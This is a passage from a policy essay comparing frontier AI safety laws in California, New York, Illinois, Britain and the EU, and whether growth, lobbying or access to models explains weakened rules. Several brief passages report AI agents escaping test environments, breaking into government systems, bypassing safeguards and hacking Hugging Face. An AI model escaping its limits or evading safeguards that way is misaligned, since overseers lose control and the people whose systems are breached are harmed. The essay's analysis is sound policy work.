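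A year later, the Office of the Governor of California used the same statistic to celebrate a safety law, SB 53, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom said California had shown that it could protect communities "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he gave the lack of national standards as another reason to act.

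Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models. That objection applies even more strongly to SB 53, which he signed, because it does the same and also exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. According to Senator Wiener's office, Wiener had already complained that the veto message faulted his bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Model size is therefore unlikely to have changed Newsom's mind.

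The governor's request for evidence is a better explanation. After the veto he appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. He then signed SB 53, which drew on the report and contains both, so he was not obviously putting growth first. But the experts did not conclude that the danger had shrunk, and they also recommended outside assessment of developers, which SB 53 does not require.

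### What California cut in the summer of 2025

In July the Assembly committee had turned that recommendation into a duty. From 2030, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer was following its own safety plan. By September the duty was gone. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists it among changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They also:

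- lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The July version required developers to report any theft of weights. The final law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, which may be too late to help. The break-ins by models under test in 2026 would probably not have to be reported either, since nobody was physically hurt.

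Lawmakers did broaden the rules in one way, by lowering the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The opponents were mostly business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic supported the bill. Some opponents had used the growth argument against SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that bill put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". But the committee did not say that lawmakers accepted this argument, and it does not explain the cuts well. An audit that starts in 2030 and applies to a few very rich companies cannot have much effect on California's economy. It is a nuisance to those companies, so lobbying is the more natural explanation.

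Some politicians were receptive to lobbying. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says SB 1047 had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about offending the large technology companies. Their nervousness may come from the companies' donations or their importance to the state's economy. It can come from both, as Driouich and Kallis would expect.

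### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that she reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused. Hochul and Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, reached a deal for her to sign it and for lawmakers to amend it afterwards, as New York allows.

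| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computation | California's test, $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million for each | $1 million, $3 million |

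The first column draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

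New York's law kept its strongest advantage over California's, the short deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that developers in New York must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has happened, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will monitor developers. But the final law dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers must still publish safety plans, though no longer before they release a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

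Dependence on AI-led growth is a weak explanation for these cuts. In 2024 New York had 5.8% of America's job advertisements in AI and California had 15.7%, yet Hochul wanted almost exactly the law Newsom had signed. An AI crash would hurt New York's budget through Wall Street, but so would any other market crash. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups which had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for the changes. Copying California also spares companies from following two sets of rules, but that doesn't explain why the fine for a first violation fell by 90%.

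### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, resembles the other two but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years before those that California dropped would have started, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state has little tax revenue to lose by regulating them. Because the developers want to offer their models there, a company in San Francisco will have to hire an auditor even though California decided not to require one. This limits how much any state can protect its AI industry through lenient rules. It also weakens a company's threat to leave California, because although the state would lose the employees' taxes, the company would still have to follow the rules wherever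 it sold its models.

### Did dependence prevent regulation, or only keep it mild?

On one reading, California disproves the claim. Tax on stock pay made up about 10% of withholding both in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in 2025, when he signed SB 53. The state was equally dependent both times, so dependence alone can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53 has stayed in force while the share has risen to 13%.

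On the other reading, dependence limited how strict the law could be. Newsom vetoed the bill that required testing and banned risky releases, then signed one that did neither. The differences between the three states also fit this reading. California, which has the most at stake, gives developers 15 days to report an incident and requires no audit. New York, with less at stake, gives them 72 hours, and Illinois, with the least, requires audits.

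That pattern suggests that dependence weakens safety laws, but each law was also stricter than the one before it. By July 2026 models were more capable, the public was more worried, and Illinois lawmakers could see that the industry had survived California's law. Three states are too few to separate the effect of dependence from that of timing. Dependence also does not easily explain why the federal government, which is less dependent than California, has not adopted even California's mild duties.

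The second reading still describes the outcome better. None of the three laws requires a developer to pass a test before releasing a model or lets officials block a release. The cause remains in doubt, because companies that lobby against strict rules and officials who fear for the economy would both accept disclosure rules instead.

### Whether governors escape the blame for growth

States may be able to regulate more freely because voters hold the president responsible for the economy. In Fair's equation, national growth affects the vote for the president's party, and no governor controls national growth. If a state law slowed the AI industry slightly, the loss would be spread across the country, and voters would mostly blame Washington. This could help explain why Illinois acted when Congress did not.

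This argument works less well for California, because its governor is responsible for the state budget. The federal government can borrow when revenue falls, but California has to balance its budget every year. If a crash in AI shares reduced the state's revenue, Becerra would have to cut health care or raise taxes, and voters would know the decision was his. He therefore has more reason than a president to worry about Nvidia's share price, though less reason to worry about GDP.

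States also have a reason to regulate too little. If a safety law prevents a catastrophe, the whole country benefits, but the states where developers are based bear most of the cost. A state that considered only its own interests would leave regulation to other states.

A simpler explanation for the state laws is that Congress had not passed an AI safety law of its own. Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Newsom promised to seek alignment with national standards if they "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill". Party also helps explain the laws, since all three governors are Democrats who had little to lose by defying Trump.

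### What the states had at stake and what they gave up

About 6% of California's revenue comes from taxes on stock pay at ten technology companies, and taxes on investors' gains bring in more. Only part of this revenue depends on frontier models, and requiring developers to publish safety plans and report accidents puts almost none of it at risk. SB 1047 would have put more at risk because it could have kept a model off the market, but only if the model was too dangerous to release. New York and Illinois had much less revenue at risk.

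Newsom gave innovation as a secondary reason for the veto and never publicly cited the budget. When he signed SB 53, he presented safety and a thriving industry as compatible. The Assembly committee attributed the later cuts to opposition from industry groups. Hochul talked about protecting the public even as she weakened the bill.

California dropped mandatory testing, shutdown controls, yearly audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York dropped most of its fines and its own ban on such releases. Both states kept binding duties that no federal law imposes, and Illinois's law includes the yearly audits that California dropped.

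Lobbying explains the cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than growth does, because the cuts spared a few companies some work but made little difference to either state's economy. The veto of SB 1047 comes closer to putting growth ahead of safety. Newsom accepted that the danger was real, yet after a year of study he signed SB 53, which left out most of SB 1047's protections. But he had also asked for better evidence, and the experts who provided it gave priority to transparency.

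## Britain's postponed AI law

Britain's Labour Party promised a binding law on frontier AI before California, New York or Illinois had one, but its government still hasn't introduced a bill. The pledge, made under Keir Starmer before the July 2024 election, was for "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a large majority, so Parliament would probably have passed whatever ministers proposed.

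### Two years of delay

In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate in 2025. He wanted to make the leading developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute in 2023 to test new models for dangerous abilities. Kyle's law would have required little of the developers beyond the tests they had already agreed to.

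Starmer had also made growth the first of his five "missions", and aimed for the fastest sustained growth in the G7. In January 2025 he published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted its fifty recommendations. They included special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. The government cited an estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Ministers still promised to consult on the AI bill.

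In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. The government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. That month Kyle renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. Critch and Luke's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* connects the government's AI strategy to growth, Starmer's "number one mission". The Guardian reported the same month that ministers had delayed the bill to keep in step with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a bigger bill that would also settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted books and music.

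The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill intended to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI and to advance innovation in support of the growth agenda. In September 2026, soon after Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, The Guardian reported that the draft plans had lapsed. That same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps against some risks, especially those to national security.

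Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out a law. In a letter to MPs on 23 September, Narayan (2026) called the public's safety and security the "overriding priority" and kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later, at the Labour conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thinks the copyright claim overstates the law, since developers can buy licences, and those that don't will normally face a lawsuit rather than prosecution. Narayan's argument also covers only models trained in Britain, while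 most of the danger would come from models trained elsewhere.

### How a forecast becomes money

California already collects billions of dollars in tax from AI companies and their employees. Britain's hopes rest much more on future growth, but its budget rules can let a chancellor spend money now based on expected growth.

A rule that Rachel Reeves set as chancellor in October 2024 required forecast revenue to cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. The forecast comes from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and depends heavily on how fast the OBR thinks productivity will grow. If it expects workers to produce more in 2029, it also expects the government to collect more tax that year. The chancellor can then promise more spending today without breaking the rule.

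Lower growth forecasts also reduce expected revenue. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, which took about £16 billion off expected revenue in 2029–30. Reeves raised taxes and kept a margin of about £22 billion against her fiscal rule.

Economists at the OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. If the OBR added the low figure to the growth it already forecasts, and revenue responded as it did in 2025, the chancellor would gain about £21 billion, nearly doubling Reeves's margin. The high figure would bring in about £69 billion, more than any tax rise a minister would dare to propose.

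A chancellor therefore has a strong reason to want the OBR to predict strong growth from AI. But the OBR made its 2025 downgrade after a year in which ministers had constantly promoted AI, so their enthusiasm doesn't guarantee a higher forecast. If the OBR did accept a forecast that proved too high, a later chancellor would have to cover the shortfall.

A chancellor seems to have less reason to fear a testing requirement. The OBR would lower its forecast only if it thought the rule would slow productivity growth across the economy. A duty on a few mostly American developers probably wouldn't do that unless it kept their models out of Britain. The fiscal argument against a law therefore depends on whether Britain would lose access to those models.

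### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

Burnham's government links AI to growth as firmly as Starmer's did, but also to national security. In its first weeks it put chips, drones and AI into a single industrial strategy, with £1.1 billion for AI chips, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026).

A larger package followed on 24 October. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, promised "AI-enabled growth" across the country. The part of the package devoted to security adds up to £415 million:

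- £165 million for protection against biological threats, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for AI-based cyber defence.

The Treasury justifies this spending by its effect on growth. It reasons that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand attacks, and that better protection will give investors the confidence to build there. So the government agrees that safety can support growth, but it is buying much of that safety with public money instead of imposing strict rules. Lindblom had in mind public spending that would compensate for such rules.

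OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The laboratory may well be worth having, but a minister who depends on two companies for a flagship project will find it more awkward to impose legal duties on them.

On 30 November, Burnham read a committee of senior MPs a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned, with a good deal of uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Developers were already using AI to build their next models. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the government in November than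 in the previous six months combined.

He said that humans must always keep control of AI, and he set out four principles, or "guardrails", for other countries to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
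4. AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. At home he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), so an American developer could ignore all four principles without breaking British law.

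### Powers in a cyber security bill

Ministers have been seeking some binding powers through separate legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass. The bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has added two sets of powers relevant to AI.

In August the government proposed that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to remove equipment they had already installed. The powers are based on those Britain used against the Chinese firm Huawei, and ministers could use them without publicly naming the supplier, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. A minister could presumably use such an order to remove a dangerous model from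 power stations and hospitals, but not to stop its sale to the public.

The second proposal, from 19 October, targets AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and to stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

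Smith opposes the clause and may be overstating its scope, as critics of a power often do. But if she is right, the government has asked Parliament for the power to impose binding rules on some AI developers, while refusing to impose them on all. Ministers would not be obliged to use the power, and they would first have to consult industry and write detailed regulations. The clause concerns cyberattacks, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous because it can help design a biological virus. Even so, a government determined to keep AI companies free of binding rules would be unlikely to have proposed it.

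### Reynolds's reason

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent experts to test frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds prefers to rely on sector regulators (EconoTimes 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

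He spoke six days after Burnham's statement and shortly after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. Nobody in the government had suggested the danger was shrinking.

Britain depends on foreign models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are American or Chinese. If these companies withdrew their models from Britain, British firms would lose tools that their competitors kept, and network defenders would lose the models that find weaknesses fastest.

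Britain could set safety standards for AI models developed abroad, as it does for cars, most of which it imports. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, made a similar argument when he said that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Illinois already regulates developers based elsewhere, and Britain's economy is about three times as big, so a developer would lose more by leaving the British market than by leaving Illinois.

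Smith cites some evidence on whether companies would stay away. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain has no AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or the companies' own plans. The EU does have an AI law, which can explain at most the four-point difference between the two figures.

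Getting new models late would also do Britain much less harm than never getting them. Suppose, very pessimistically, that a testing law delayed every new model by two months, and that all the growth the OECD economists expect depends on having the newest model. Britain would then always be two months behind where it would otherwise have been. With AI adding 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to growth each year, output would be 0.07% to 0.22% lower, or about £2 billion to £6 billion a year. That is a substantial sum, but small compared with the projected gains, most of which Britain would lose if it were permanently excluded. Reynolds's argument works only if permanent exclusion is likely, and he offered no evidence that it is.

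### When Washington asked developers not to share

Reynolds's worry makes more sense for the AI Security Institute than for the public. The institute needs to see models before release, and companies grant this access voluntarily. Officials fear that a new regulator would end that access, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites.

The institute's access to American AI models before release could easily end. The Trump administration had recently asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

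Reynolds can cite this episode because it showed that the US government can shut out British testers whether or not the companies object. If it made the same request after Britain passed a law, a developer would have to refuse its own government or leave the British market, and most would probably leave.

But the episode also counts against him, because Britain had no AI law when Washington made the request. Ministers had postponed the bill, renamed the institute and declined to sign the Paris declaration, and none of this protected the institute's access. If restraint doesn't secure access, the case for restraint is weaker. With a law in place, a developer that wanted to cooperate could at least tell Washington that it couldn't sell in Britain unless it cooperated.

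The kind of law matters too. Two days before The Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If Britain required them to report the same incidents, they would have to send the reports to one more recipient and perhaps fill in another form. A company seems very unlikely to abandon a market of nearly 70 million people over that.

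### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee had already answered the claim that Britain must choose between growth and rules. It began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, and then from representatives of the companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee, which has a Labour majority and includes Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November.

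The committee argues that a country like Britain gets growth from AI by using it throughout the economy, and that people and firms will not use what they don't trust. AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, and the committee thinks this has damaged trust. In its view, rules that control the risks would restore that trust, so more people would use AI and the economy would grow faster. The committee adds that Britain could sell its skill in testing AI to other countries.

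To estimate the potential gain, the committee converts the OECD range into money, which gives up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the range. The same arithmetic puts the bottom at about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protections and made recommendations on each. The gaps in the rules for releasing a model are the most relevant here:

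| | Britain in early December 2026 | What the committee found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a model before release | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | Legal powers to obtain access |
| Evidence of safety before release | Voluntary | Proof of safety, with independent verification |
| Reporting incidents | No general duty on developers | Mandatory reporting |
| Stopping a release | No general power | Power to restrict or halt it |
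| Releasing a model's weights for anyone to copy | No special safeguards | Stronger safeguards, because the release is irreversible |

The other proposals cover the definition of acceptable risk, models that companies use internally before release, liability for harm and whistleblower protection. The committee also considers a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Together, the proposals would go further than any of the American state laws. They extend to a power to stop a release, but not to a pause.

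The government already accepts that Britain needs public trust to benefit from AI, but there is disagreement about whether trust requires law. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that Britain can capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing.

The link between trust and use is weaker than the committee suggests. People often use free and convenient things even if they distrust them, as many young Americans do with AI. The argument works better for organisations. A hospital that lets an AI agent work on patient records is responsible for the result, and it will be more willing to use the agent if an independent body has tested it and the developer is liable for faults.

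The need for customers' trust is also a better argument for some rules than for others. If developers must report incidents, customers can learn which systems fail. A rule against a catastrophe that has never happened may be sensible, but it does little for today's sales because few customers are staying away for fear of it. Companies could also win trust with a reassuring label that means nothing. The OECD figures estimate what AI may add to productivity, but they don't show how much of that depends on regulation.

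The committee has a stronger case about voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the two disagree about a danger. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had raised the same doubt in September, after several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

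### Growth, access and the missing bill

Little British revenue or employment depends on developing frontier models, and far more depends on hopes of using them. The promised law would have threatened those hopes only if it kept models out of the country. A two-month delay in their arrival would cost perhaps 0.2% of GDP at worst, and a duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers would cost almost nothing.

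Starmer's ministers treated growth as a reason for caution about legislating. Growth was their first mission, and according to The Guardian they worried about deterring AI companies. The reasoning has changed under Burnham, and Reynolds's stated reason for caution is access. Burnham lists growth among the benefits of AI, but neither he nor Reynolds has said that Britain should accept more danger for its sake.

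Britain had no binding rule to weaken, but the government gave up its promise to make pre-release testing compulsory. More than two years after the election, testing was still voluntary. The government kept the AI Security Institute and increased its funding, and the cyber security bill may yet provide limited powers over some developers.

Other factors may also explain the delays. The dispute over copyright helps explain the one in June 2025. The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Onwurah complained of a conflict of interest when Clifford, who wrote the action plan, took what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. But he took that job long after the first delays, and Burnham says that people in the AI laboratories, including Anthropic, told him intervention was needed. American pressure could explain delays throughout the period,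 from the wish to keep in step with Trump in 2025 to the request about testing in 2026.

Worry about access to American models only partly competes with growth as an explanation for the postponement. A minister may want the models for cyber defence, which has nothing to do with GDP, or for growth, because the Treasury is counting on British firms to use them. But, as with rivalry between states, a rule that binds every country would remove the worry about access and leave the worry about cost. Burnham is asking the G20 for something close to what Byrne's committee wants at home, which supports access as the explanation. This evidence is limited, because calling for an international agreement is easy and reaching one can take years.

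The government could show that access is its real reason by legislating now where access is not at risk, for example by protecting AI developers' employees in Britain from dismissal if they report a risk. No developer will withdraw from Britain over such a law. If ministers reject even that, Reynolds's explanation will not be enough. For now, Starmer's postponement in early 2025 is more likely than Reynolds's refusal to be a case of putting growth ahead of safety, because Starmer's ministers feared for investment and had no evidence that the risk had fallen. Reynolds's refusal came when the government's own experts thought the risk was rising, but it was due more to Britain's weak position towards Washington than to its need for growth.

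## The European Union's AI Act and its amendment

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier models, while Britain keeps postponing its own. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and companies have had to comply with it in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for everyday uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, but did not change the rules for frontier models.

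### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems based on their use. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and the courts. They also cover AI that keeps a product safe, such as software that stops a lift door from closing on someone.

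Under these rules, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must examine its training data for bias, document how the software works, make sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking, and show that the software is accurate and secure. For most uses the company assesses its own compliance, but it must keep evidence that a regulator can inspect.

A separate set of rules applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, whatever people use them for. Every developer must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that it could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer must then also:

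- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the serious risks;
- protect the model from theft;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

A voluntary code of practice, which most major developers have signed, describes how to meet these duties. The Act goes further than the three American state laws by requiring developers to test their models. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, though models do not need official approval before release.

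### From Draghi's report to the Omnibus

A month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He found that AI start-ups in the EU received 6% of the world's funding for such companies, against 61% for American firms and 17% for Chinese ones, according to ANSA (2024). Draghi expected European industry to become more productive by building AI into its factories and services, and he thought regulation stood in the way. The EU had about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators for digital networks. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* quotes a passage in which he gave the AI Act's extra duties for the largest general-purpose models as an example of such regulation. He also argued that only large companies, many of them foreign, could afford to comply with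 such rules.

The Commission adopted much of this programme. It presented a "competitiveness compass" in January 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report*. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten packages that the Commission proposed from February 2025 onward to simplify EU laws on subjects ranging from farming to chemicals. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. The duties for general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August.

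By September Draghi's objections had shifted to the high-risk rules. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) told a conference that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities", but that the high-risk rules "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". A rule's drawbacks are hard to learn if it never takes effect, though firms preparing for it can report some of them. Draghi also wanted regulators to rely more on judging AI by what it does in practice, and less on requirements that companies must meet in advance.

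The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on a version in May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

### What the Omnibus changed

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

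| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
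| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for nudification and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products, but some of its effects will last longer. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling software for ranking applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without ever meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to release the software before August 2026 to qualify for this exemption. Software companies revise their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

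The Omnibus also lightened several duties. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding. More medium-sized companies can use simplified paperwork. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

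The amendment removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate law on machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for other products. If the new requirements are as strong as the old ones, manufacturers will have one set of rules instead of two and factory workers will be as well protected as before, but weaker requirements would reduce that protection.

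Lawmakers strengthened the Act in other respects. The ban on nudification covers apps that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to systems made for this purpose and to general image generators whose developers have not taken reasonable precautions to prevent such images. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's platform X, which reportedly created millions of such images of real people, including children.

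The AI Office now also supervises most of the chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI on the largest online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order access to its systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have shifted the duty to promote understanding of AI from companies to governments. It would also have stopped requiring companies to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in the final law, but in a weaker form.

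### Missing standards or competitiveness?

The Commission gave two reasons for the delay, and they have different implications for whether growth was the cause.

The practical reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires training data of suitable quality, for example, but leaves it to technical standards to specify how to measure quality. Once the EU has recognised a standard, regulators presume that a company which follows it has met the legal requirement. Without one, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and may have to redo the work later. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European committee drafting the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the original deadline. Many governments had also been late in appointing the authorities meant to enforce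 the rules.

The other reason was competitiveness. The European Commission placed its proposal within a programme to "strengthen the European Union's (EU) competitiveness and lighten the regulatory burdens", and announced the package as *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that Europe had not yet gained the full benefits of the digital revolution and that "we cannot afford to pay the price for failing to keep up" (Reuters, quoted in Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*). After the May agreement, the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the law as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness" and attributed the new dates to the need to have standards ready first.

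In the final law, the passage justifying the new dates mentions only the late standards and authorities and the costs that would result. Competitiveness appears elsewhere, in a passage about companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product safety law. The public announcements put competitiveness first. Officials had reason to adapt the argument to each audience, since a legal text must justify the particular change it makes and a press release is meant to please business. The delays and competitiveness also overlap as reasons, because missing standards matter mostly by raising compliance costs.

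The length of the delay helps to tell them apart. Under the Commission's first proposal, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The rules for products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. If the committee had finished in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed this at once, the rules would have started in about June 2027 for uses such as hiring and December 2027 for products. The final dates are roughly six and eight months later.

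So the lack of standards may not explain the whole delay. But the standards could be late again, and fixed dates avoid giving companies that dislike the rules a reason to work slowly on the standards, which industry experts help to write.

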